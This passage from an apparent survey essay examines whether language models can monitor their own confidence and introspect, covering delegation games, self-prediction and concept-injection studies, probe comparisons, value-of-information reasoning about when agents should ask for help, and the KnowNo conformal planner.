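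Some of her evidence comes from children who seem to have the procedural kind without the conceptual kind. In one study, children aged three and a half matched animals with objects and then rated their confidence on a row of faces. Their ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. In another, three-year-olds skipped difficult trials sensibly, and how well they did this was unrelated to how well they understood that other people can have false beliefs.

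The contrary view is that metacognition requires thinking of a mental state as a mental state, which children begin to do at around five. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds a version of this view. He thinks an uncertain animal has a question about the world, such as where the food is, and its curiosity makes it search without monitoring its own memory. He and a co-author suggested that uncertainty may feel bad because of the risk of missing a reward.

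Proust replies that about a fifth of the neurons in one part of the rats' brains predicted whether a choice was right, and that their activity followed accuracy more closely than expected reward. Animals will also accept a smaller reward to find out sooner whether food is coming, which suggests that they value information in itself. Carruthers has acknowledged this finding, and the two accounts now predict much of the same behaviour. Proust suspects that Carruthers's theory will come close to hers once it explains how an animal detects a gap in its information and judges the gap's size. Opt-out tests alone can't show which account is right, because an animal that represents "I don't know" and one that responds to a slow or weak memory may decline the same trials.

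### An animal test for machines

In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave a standard opt-out task to deep reinforcement learning agents and vision-language models. The systems had to learn to tell apart two stimuli that were more similar in some trials than in others. They received a reward for a right choice and a penalty for a wrong one, and they could decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined at different levels of similarity, and found only limited evidence that the systems monitored their own uncertainty.

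Even a clear positive result would have been open to the associative objection. Similarity is a property of the stimuli, so an agent could learn that declining brings more reward when two stimuli look alike. A reinforcement learning agent acquires all its behaviour by learning from reward. To find out what it had learned to respond to, researchers could compare repeated trials with the same pair of stimuli, as in the rat experiment, and check whether the agent declined more often when it was about to choose wrongly.

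### The Delegate Game

Ackerman designed two games for language models on the same principle. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or leave it to a simulated teammate, and the aim is to maximise the team's total of right answers. The game has three stages:

1. The model answers every question alone, which gives a baseline. There are 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.
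2. The model sees a record of 50 other questions with its own answers. The record shows how often the teammate was right, but not how often the model was.
3. The model receives new questions one at a time and either answers or delegates. It doesn't have to state any confidence.

If the model uses its own confidence, it should tend to answer the questions it got right at baseline and delegate those it got wrong. But it could do the same by recognising questions that look difficult. Ackerman therefore adjusted for each question's subject, length and share of non-letter characters. He also adjusted for human ratings of difficulty on the science questions and for the type of answer required on the factual ones. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he also adjusted for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would answer correctly.

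After these adjustments, many of the 17 models still showed a statistically significant link between being right at baseline and choosing to answer. The highest partial correlation was 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Few models showed a link on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. The newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may do better still.

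A simple case without the adjustments helps show what 0.3 means. Suppose a model can get half of the questions right, and it chooses half to answer and leaves the rest to a teammate who has a 50% chance on every question. With a correlation of 0.3, the model would answer 65% of the questions it can get right and 35% of those it can't. The team would get 57.5% right, compared with 50% for either player alone. With perfect self-knowledge, the team would get 75%.

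Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team score higher than the better player would have alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Most other models' teams scored well below the better player. Hampton's criteria are less demanding, since declining only has to improve performance on the main task. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, eight of 11 models gained more accuracy than chance would explain on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short-answer factual ones.

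However, correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence. A model that is confident but wrong will choose to answer, which counts against it in the analysis even though it acted on its confidence. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's baseline token probabilities, which is low when one option gets nearly all the probability. In multiple-choice questions, entropy predicted delegation better than correctness did, with a partial correlation of almost 0.5 for the best model. The model cannot read these probabilities as it chooses, but it may have access to some earlier internal signal correlated with them.

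Several things may have weakened the link. All but a few models delegated more when the teammate was better, but OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate, GPT-5 most of all. Some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Grok 3 had the opposite bias and sometimes deferred to a teammate who had got only 5 of 50 questions right. Also, when the models chose to answer rather than delegate, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given at baseline, so their confidence may have changed too.

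A model may also act on its confidence but ignore what is at stake. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, let seven models answer a question or consult an expert for a stated score penalty. All seven asked more often when they were less confident. But they still asked in between 21% and 94% of trials when the penalty was so high that even a right answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer of their own. Unlike the token-collecting monkeys, which took account of possible losses as well as their uncertainty, these models largely failed to account for the losses.

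### The Second Chance Game

Knowing that one can answer a question is different from knowing what one's answer will be, as when a word is on the tip of one's tongue. Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test again and is told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It is then asked for a different answer without being shown the earlier one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would normally say and avoid it.

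Models also change some answers just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version in which the earlier response was "lost in transmission" and the model had to choose again. He then calculated

normalised change = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) ÷ (100% − change rate in the neutral version)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its score is 30/80, or about 0.38. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. Many newer models scored above zero, but the best made only about half of the changes they should have.

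A model might also change its answers without anticipating them, and Ackerman checked three such strategies:

- It might pick an option at random. But nearly all models did better than chance on questions they had previously got wrong.
- It might pick an implausible option. But when most models changed an answer, they usually moved to the option they had ranked second at baseline. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 did so in 57% of its changes on science questions and 71% on factual ones, where a random choice among the other three options would give 33%.
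- It might make its choices noisier. This would raise the entropy of its token probabilities, which happened with Grok 3 and Qwen 3 but not with GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all the checks on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Their results depend heavily on the entropy check, because noise would also favour the second-ranked option. When two options are close, a small disturbance can swap them. Consistent with this, models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at baseline. Ackerman expected the reverse, since a model should be better able to predict and avoid its usual answer when it is sure of that answer. The best evidence for self-prediction is therefore indirect and comes from three models by one developer.

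The models also ranked differently in the two games. In the interim report, Grok 3 and GPT-4o both showed a significant link between baseline correctness and delegation on all four question sets, while GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o. In the Second Chance Game, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed every check, and Grok 3 failed the noise check. Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer is a separate skill from judging confidence, and a rarer one, and that post-training probably affects both.

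### Own confidence or surface difficulty

A model that delegates the questions it would fail may be monitoring its own confidence, or it may have learned which kinds of questions people and machines usually get wrong. Testing it on new questions does not rule out the second explanation, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what is obscure or difficult. New questions only rule out the possibility that an agent is responding to past rewards for particular stimuli.

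Ackerman's results show that models rely on such cues. Together, the surface features and the model's guess about how well people would do often predicted delegation at least as strongly as the model's own baseline results. Many models used the cues badly. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with better performance. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they answered these better than average.

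The link with baseline confidence remained after Ackerman adjusted for the cues, which suggests that they are not the whole explanation. In the main game, the letters for the possible answers compete with the letter for delegating, so a model might delegate because no answer is strong, without any monitoring, much as an infant might turn to its parent because no answer comes to mind. To test this, Ackerman used a variant in which models first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. The effect was smaller, but most of the models he selected for this check still showed it. The models could still read the question before choosing, so the variant doesn't rule out surface cues.

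*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses a broader set of controls. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions so that their confidence could be measured, then saw the same questions with an option to abstain. The analysis adjusted for alternative explanations of abstention: how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how closely outside sources matched the question, and ten numerical summaries of the question's content. Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as these factors did.

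The researchers then changed the internal activity of one of these models, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference in its activity between 25 confident trials and 25 unconfident ones, all of which it had answered correctly, and added or subtracted that difference from its activity as it worked on other questions. Shifting the activity towards confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting it the other way made the model abstain more. This is causal evidence, but its interpretation is uncertain because the researchers defined a confident trial as one in which the best answer's probability was far above that of the option to abstain. The intervention may therefore have acted partly on the tendency to abstain itself.

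In reasoning models, written doubt can have a similar effect. *Nudgeability* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a sentence expressing either confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning, just before the model decided whether to solve a problem itself or use a tool. Doubt led to more tool use, by more than 60 percentage points in the most extreme cases. But the problems on which models changed their decision were only weakly related to those they could not solve alone. Without an inserted sentence, the models' decisions partly reflected their competence, so the inserted words seem to have influenced decisions largely independently of competence.

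Even if confidence drives delegation, that confidence may be mostly an estimate of how hard the question is for any model. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) cites work showing that difficulty shared across models drives their confidence, and that much of what a model's hidden states reveal about its correctness is also shared with other models. Ackerman did not adjust for how well other models did on each question. A stricter version of his game would use questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. Both models would get the same wording, so if each delegated more of the questions that only it would fail, surface difficulty could not be the reason. Kadavath and colleagues made this kind of comparison for P(IK) and found only small differences.

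## How reporting one's knowledge differs from introspection

A model is introspecting if it judges its own state, but not if it judges only the difficulty of the question. This difference may not matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model's answer.

A knowledge report describes what an agent can get right about the world, and it can rest on any evidence. For example, an agent that has read a log of its past results could warn that it often miscounts pit stops. Introspection concerns the agent's internal states, such as which answers it is considering and how strongly. It requires what researchers call privileged access, a way of learning about those states that outside observers lack.

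The outside observer here is someone who can see the model's inputs and outputs, and perhaps its training data. A developer with a probe can also read the hidden states, so the model's access is privileged only relative to people who lack such tools.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) turn the definition of introspection into a test. A model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" may be true, but the model probably learned it in training. A model may have introspected to report "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication", unless developers had corrected its answers many times, in which case another model could reach the same conclusion from the corrections.

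The test needs a second model because an agent's accuracy about itself doesn't show whether it introspects. Suppose an observer has watched the pit-stop agent handle thousands of requests, and now predicts which new ones it will get wrong exactly as accurately as the agent does. A user deciding which counts to check could rely on either one equally well. The agent may be using the observer's method, or it may be introspecting and reaching equally good predictions that way.

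A researcher could tell the routes apart by changing something inside the agent, such as erasing what it had learned about one table, while keeping the requests the same. An agent that monitors its own state could adjust its predictions at once, but the observer would have to wait for new errors.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues built such an observer out of a second language model. The experiment had three steps:

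1. They trained a model on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its own answers. If it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", for example, the second character of its answer is "u".
2. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.
3. They asked both models to predict the first model's answers to kinds of prompts that neither had met in this training.

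Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the results. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

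Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer and then computing the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared when Llama had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour.

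These models also needed special training. Before it, they predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for introspection in 21 open models without any such training. They compared two measures of a model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not:

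- the direct measure, which is the difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences;
- the prompted measure, which is how strongly the model favours one sentence when someone asks it which is better English.

If a model introspects, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's. But this could also happen without introspection, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. Song and colleagues therefore adjusted for the similarity between the two models' direct preferences. The models they compared included some that differed only in the random seed used for training.

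A model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models still chose the grammatical sentence well above chance, whether judged by their answers or their probabilities, so they had understood the question. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result on four sets of 1,000 items, including random strings of words with no right answer.

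Song and colleagues argue that similarity may also explain Binder's result. GPT-4o differs from Llama in training data and design, and it may predict Llama's behaviour less well than Llama does for that reason alone. A near-twin of Llama, trained on Llama's behaviour, would have made a stricter comparison. However, Song's result concerns only knowledge of language in untrained models, and a different task or a larger model might have shown an effect.

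Work from 2026 is still divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave in realistic conversations. Each model became much better at judging claims about itself, but the other model judged them equally well after training on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But the other models all came from different families, so similarity could again account for some of the advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in frontier models, but performance did not carry over easily from one model or task to another.

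### Reporting activations from labelled examples

Predicting behaviour is an indirect test of access to internal states. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested it more directly with a method borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it. The version for language models works like this:

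1. The researchers record a model's hidden states as it reads a set of sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried".
2. They choose a direction in the hidden states, which amounts to a weighted sum of the numbers, and label each sentence "high" or "low" on it.
3. They show the model a list of sentences with their labels, followed by a new sentence, and ask for its label.

Models often gave the right label. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, they did better with more examples and when the direction had a clear meaning or accounted for more of the variation in the hidden states. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that a model can monitor only a small part of its internal activity, which they call its "metacognitive space". In some settings, models could also shift their activity in a requested direction.

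But a model can often work out the label from the sentence alone. Many of the sentences describe either acceptable or unethical behaviour, so if the "high" examples are all unethical, a model can sort new sentences by ethics without consulting its hidden states. In one of two tests of this explanation in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels to get a direction that had no connection with ethics. This was still a real direction in the hidden states, so a model with access to them could have reported it, but accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

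Given the same number of examples, a simple classifier predicted labels derived from the main directions in the hidden states at least as well as the model did. The classifier was trained on the representations of the words before the model had processed them together.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt states, such as a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to rate on a three-level scale how strongly each belief figured in its processing. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that was given only two words, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier was right 50% and 55% of the time for the two beliefs, compared with 46% and 54% for Llama 3 70B. The words alone therefore contain enough information to reach the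 model's level. The scores do not show which is better at the task, because the classifier learned from several hundred examples and the model from 30.

In a further test, the researchers in the belief study injected a representation of the false answer without changing the text, and the model's reports shifted accordingly. Singh and colleagues reply that the injection would also disturb a report computed from the two words. The claims about control have a similar weakness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that the earlier experiments did not ensure that only the model could access the target, so superficial mechanisms could explain their results.

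### Noticing an injected concept

Injection changes a model's hidden states but not its prompt, so the text holds no clues to what was injected. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used injection to test Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activity while it responded to a prompt about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", added the difference to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

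A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to notice a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model that had already written the injected word, such as "dust", could infer the injection by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models almost never claimed to detect one, and Opus 4.1 never did. Injections did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

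The model still failed far more often than it succeeded. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, by a route that does not pass through the model's own output. He also requires the model to represent the fact about its state before reporting it, though he concedes that the evidence for this is only indirect. Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy alone can't establish introspection in the strong sense, in which a system represents its own states as such, because a program that printed "my activations were altered"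 whenever some internal number passed a threshold would also be accurate. Theories of animal metacognition disagree over much the same question.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect a thought in up to 54% of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it.

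Two further results separate noticing an injection from naming it. When the researchers had the model say the concept word before the question, correct naming rose more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model named the concept much less often. This suggests that the right word often comes from the injection's continuing effect on the model's output rather than from the model inspecting the injected state.

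Even the detection is partly suspect, because at many layers Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At one of the better layers for detection, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

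To test what such models detect, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. They could not distinguish these trials from real injections even when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a possible answer. The models seem to detect that something is odd, but not that someone has altered their hidden states. Claude may do better, since Lindsey found that it could name a thought injected over a sentence and still copy out the sentence correctly. But his test did not include text designed to look like an injection.

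Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's reports with an outside probe. They showed the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its hidden states during one of them, and asked it which one. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
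| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe reached 37% before any training, when the network's connections were still random. A strong disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can locate it without a general ability to inspect itself. The accuracy of the model's answers also depended heavily on the layer, falling from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers introduced the disturbance six layers later. Early in training, an outsider could find the information with a probe, but the model did not report it.

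These experiments test introspection and bear only distantly on knowledge. A model can detect an injected "dust" and still not know which of its answers are right. Even with perfect access to its internal states, it could report its uncertainty faithfully and still get the pit-stop count wrong. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction between their own task and judgements of correctness. A model can compute the second character of its answer from the answer alone, but whether the answer is true depends on facts it can't access directly. Ackerman's delegation game is a closer test of whether a model knows which of its answers are right, because it scores the model's choices against the correct answers.

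### Whether useful reports require introspection

The observer in the thought experiment helps the user without any access to the agent's internal states. This suggests a general argument:

1. To help an agent, a person needs to know where its knowledge runs out.
2. Any reliable source of that information will do.
3. Track records and outside probes are reliable sources.
4. An agent can therefore give useful knowledge reports without introspecting.

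An agent can report what it knows without having privileged access to that knowledge. For example, a developer could give it a summary of its past errors, or the output of a probe, and the agent could then warn the user that it usually gets this kind of request wrong. It would be using information that the developer also has.

The first premise requires more than a probability. A user told that a count has a 30% chance of being wrong knows that something may be missing, but not that it is the cut-off. A track record usually gives only the probability, unless someone has sorted the errors by cause. In the pit-stop task, though, anyone who had read the tables and notes could see that they give no cut-off, so the agent can report this gap without introspecting.

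A developer may want to know why a model chose 25 seconds, or whether it knowingly submitted a bad answer. These questions are about the model's internal states, and a reliable estimate of its error rate would not answer them. The argument therefore applies to an agent's reports of what it knows, not to every report it might make about itself.

The second premise holds only if the warning arrives before the agent acts. A predictor that needs to see the finished answer can flag a doubtful count, but it can't help an agent decide whether to start a long job. Some signals come early. *LLM Microscope* (2025) predicted with about 75% accuracy whether an answer would be right, using the model's activity at the first token of its output. The model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated.

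The third premise is a factual claim, and the most direct evidence for it comes from *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama3-70B to predict which questions it would answer correctly in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and those of Qwen, which is much like the observer in the thought experiment, were right 78.2% of the time.

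This comparison does not show that either model could pick out the questions Llama would miss. Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected it to be right would have scored about the same as both models.

In a more informative experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which answers eight models had got right and wrong. Given a question and Llama3-70B's answer, it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. This shows that a track record can give a better warning of errors than a model's untrained confidence. It doesn't show that Llama lacks private information about its answers, because the small model was trained for this task and Llama's confidence was not.

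Models may still have some private information. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. The two kinds of probe usually did about equally well over all questions. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so signs that one model would succeed usually predicted the other's success too.

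Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a stricter comparison than Ackerman's games made. On factual questions, probes of the model's own hidden states now did better than probes of the other model's. Across four models and three sets of factual questions, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. There was no advantage in mathematics. One model's training data may cover an event that another's doesn't, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem itself.

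This private information supports the third premise as much as it threatens it. The probe extracted it from the hidden states, and the experiment doesn't show that the models could report it themselves. But many people use a model only through a chat window, where they can't attach a probe. They can learn what its hidden states contain only from the model's own report, so introspection would be more useful to them than to the developer.

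#### New questions

One objection is that a track record doesn't help with a question unlike any in the record. Binder and colleagues note that even someone with full access to a model's training data might find it impractical to work out what the model knows in every domain. An agent that could check its own memory would not need a record of similar questions. The known-entity features described earlier may give a model a crude form of this ability, since they respond to whether a name is familiar.

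The outside predictor built by Xiao and colleagues handled new models and questions better than this objection suggests. It was trained without any answers from Qwen3-32B, yet its calibration error for that model was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own token probabilities. On a new set of questions, it ranked answers better than a predictor trained on that set. Its confidence figures needed correction, but checked answers to 5% of the questions were enough to correct them.

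A model's judgements about itself are also less reliable on new questions. P(IK), the estimate that Kadavath and colleagues' models made, before answering, of whether they knew the answer, was much less accurate on some unfamiliar tasks. The models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour improved on one closely related task in a set of self-knowledge tests, but not consistently on the others. So novelty is a problem for track records, but the introspection that researchers have measured so far does not solve it.

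A record or a familiar name may not help an agent with a single unusual question. A user might ask for the lap times of "the usual driver", a phrase that no earlier request contained. The agent can still report that the files do not identify the driver, and it only has to search them to do so.

#### Changed conditions

A record can also go out of date. Suppose the developer updates the pit-stop agent overnight, and it now fails on different requests. The observer will keep flagging the requests that the old version failed on until enough new errors come in. With 100 checked answers, the observer could estimate an error rate of around 30% to within about 9 percentage points, but estimating it as precisely for each of ten kinds of request would take about 1,000 checked answers. An agent with access to its current state might adjust before making any new errors.

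Binder and colleagues found some evidence that models can introspect. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. An observer who relied on the old record would have predicted the old behaviour. But the experiment did not test an outside model that had also seen the 1,000 answers, and such a model might have anticipated part of the change. The predictions were also still wrong almost two-thirds of the time.

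Probes can also become less reliable when conditions change, because they read the current hidden states but were trained to interpret them under earlier conditions. Rubin and colleagues found that their probes were sensitive to changes in the text and numbering of the sentences, even though the model was the same. After an update, a developer would therefore need newly checked answers to test both the probe and the record. Introspection could add most to a knowledge report when conditions have changed, because a user may need a warning before anyone has had time to check.

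## When asking for help is the best choice

An agent that has estimated its chance of being right still has to decide what to do. In the pit-stop task, it can submit a count, abstain, search the files further or ask the person who wants the count. The best choice depends on how likely each option is to produce a right answer, and on the downsides of making errors and asking questions.

Suppose a right count earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, abstaining earns 0 and asking a question costs 0.2. An agent that acts alone, with probability p of being right, earns on average

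p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero when p is above 75%, as with the t/(1 − t) penalty described earlier. If the agent instead asks a helper who is right with probability h and follows the answer, it earns 4h − 3 − 0.2 on average. With a helper who is right 90% of the time, asking is worth 0.4, so the agent should act alone only if its own confidence is above 85%. With a helper who is right 75% of the time, asking is worth −0.2, which is worse than abstaining, so the agent should act if its confidence is above 75% and otherwise abstain.

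| Agent's confidence | Value of acting alone | Best choice, 90% helper | Best choice, 75% helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.6 | Ask (0.4) | Abstain (0) |
| 80% | 0.2 | Ask (0.4) | Act (0.2) |
| 90% | 0.6 | Act (0.6) | Act (0.6) |

An agent that is 80% confident should ask one of these helpers but not the other, so it has to estimate the helper's accuracy as well as its own. At these prices, a helper is worth asking only if they are right more than 80% of the time and their accuracy exceeds the agent's by more than 5 percentage points.

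The same calculation can include searching. Suppose another search subtracts 0.05 from the agent's expected total and has a 30% chance of finding the cut-off, and the agent will ask the 90% helper if it fails. Searching first gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.53, which is better than the 0.4 from asking at once. After several failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds might be only 5%. Searching again would then give 0.38, which is less than 0.4, so the agent should ask.

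### The value of an answer

The 75% helper can be worth asking if the agent treats its answer as evidence, rather than always following it as in this example. Suppose there are two possible cut-offs and the agent is 75% sure of one of them. The helper is also right 75% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's. The two agree 62.5% of the time, and when they do, they are right 90% of the time, so acting is worth 0.6. When they disagree, both cut-offs are equally likely and the agent should abstain. Asking is therefore worth 0.625 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.175, while acting alone and abstaining are both worth 0. By the same reasoning, asking this helper is the best choice whenever the agent's own confidence is between about 63% and 82%.

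Decision theorists call the gain from an answer the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents:

value of a question = expected value of the best decision after the answer − value of the best decision now

The agent lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each possibility. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible replies, works out what it would do after each one, and averages how well those actions would turn out. It asks the best question if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts without asking.

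A question can have no value even when the agent is very uncertain. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that information has no value if it would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its next actions. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether "quick" means under 20 seconds or under 25, but no stop in the table lasted between 20 and 25 seconds. Both cut-offs give the same count, so the agent has no reason to ask.

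Whether an agent should ask for help also depends on the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, a right guess was worth 1 point when the agent had to identify an animal and 10 when it had to diagnose a disease. A question that raises the chance of a right guess by 5 percentage points adds 0.05 points to the expected score in the first game and 0.5 in the second. If asking deducts 0.1 points, the agent should ask only about the disease. A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 90%" treats both cases alike, so someone has to adjust it for each task. Across four kinds of task, Dong and colleagues found that their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

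The calculation relies on the agent's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues get by prompting the model to state them, so an overconfident model will undervalue questions. The method also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the agent lacks both the cut-off and the list of races to include, and has a 50% chance of guessing each correctly. After one perfect answer, it would still have a 50% chance of a right count and would abstain, so the method counts the first question as a loss of 0.2 points. But perfect answers to two questions would guarantee a right count, for a net gain of 0.6 points.

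Asking first may also be unnecessary if the user can correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose the user always knows the right cut-off, so asking is worth 0.8. If errors are permanent, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 95% sure. If the user will notice and correct a wrong count, and the mistake and correction together reduce the value by 0.5, acting is worth 1 − 0.5(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent is right. The threshold then falls to 60%. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include such corrections when they compare asking with acting. Their agent often concluded that asking would be no better than acting now and being corrected later.

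They also tested the method on household tasks, with a language model playing the user. The method satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Real users may be less patient than simulated ones, or may not notice an error.

### KnowNo

It is often hard to put a price on errors and questions, but a designer may be able to specify how often a robot has to succeed. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a planner called KnowNo around such a target. In their example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works like this:

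1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from those left. The person stops the robot if none of them is right.

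The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's outputs into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations and labelled the right option in each. They scored each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, then sorted the scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st score, because 85% of 401 is 341 when rounded up. If that score is 0.88, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.12.

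A new situation from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in this ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st is therefore at least 341/401, or about 85%, and in all those cases the robot keeps the right option. In symbols,

P(right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the failure rate that the designer accepts, here 15%. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter than this, so that there is only a 1% chance of having drawn a set of examples that leaves the success rate below the target.

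The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a worse model only makes the robot ask more often. In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E. KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time with both models.

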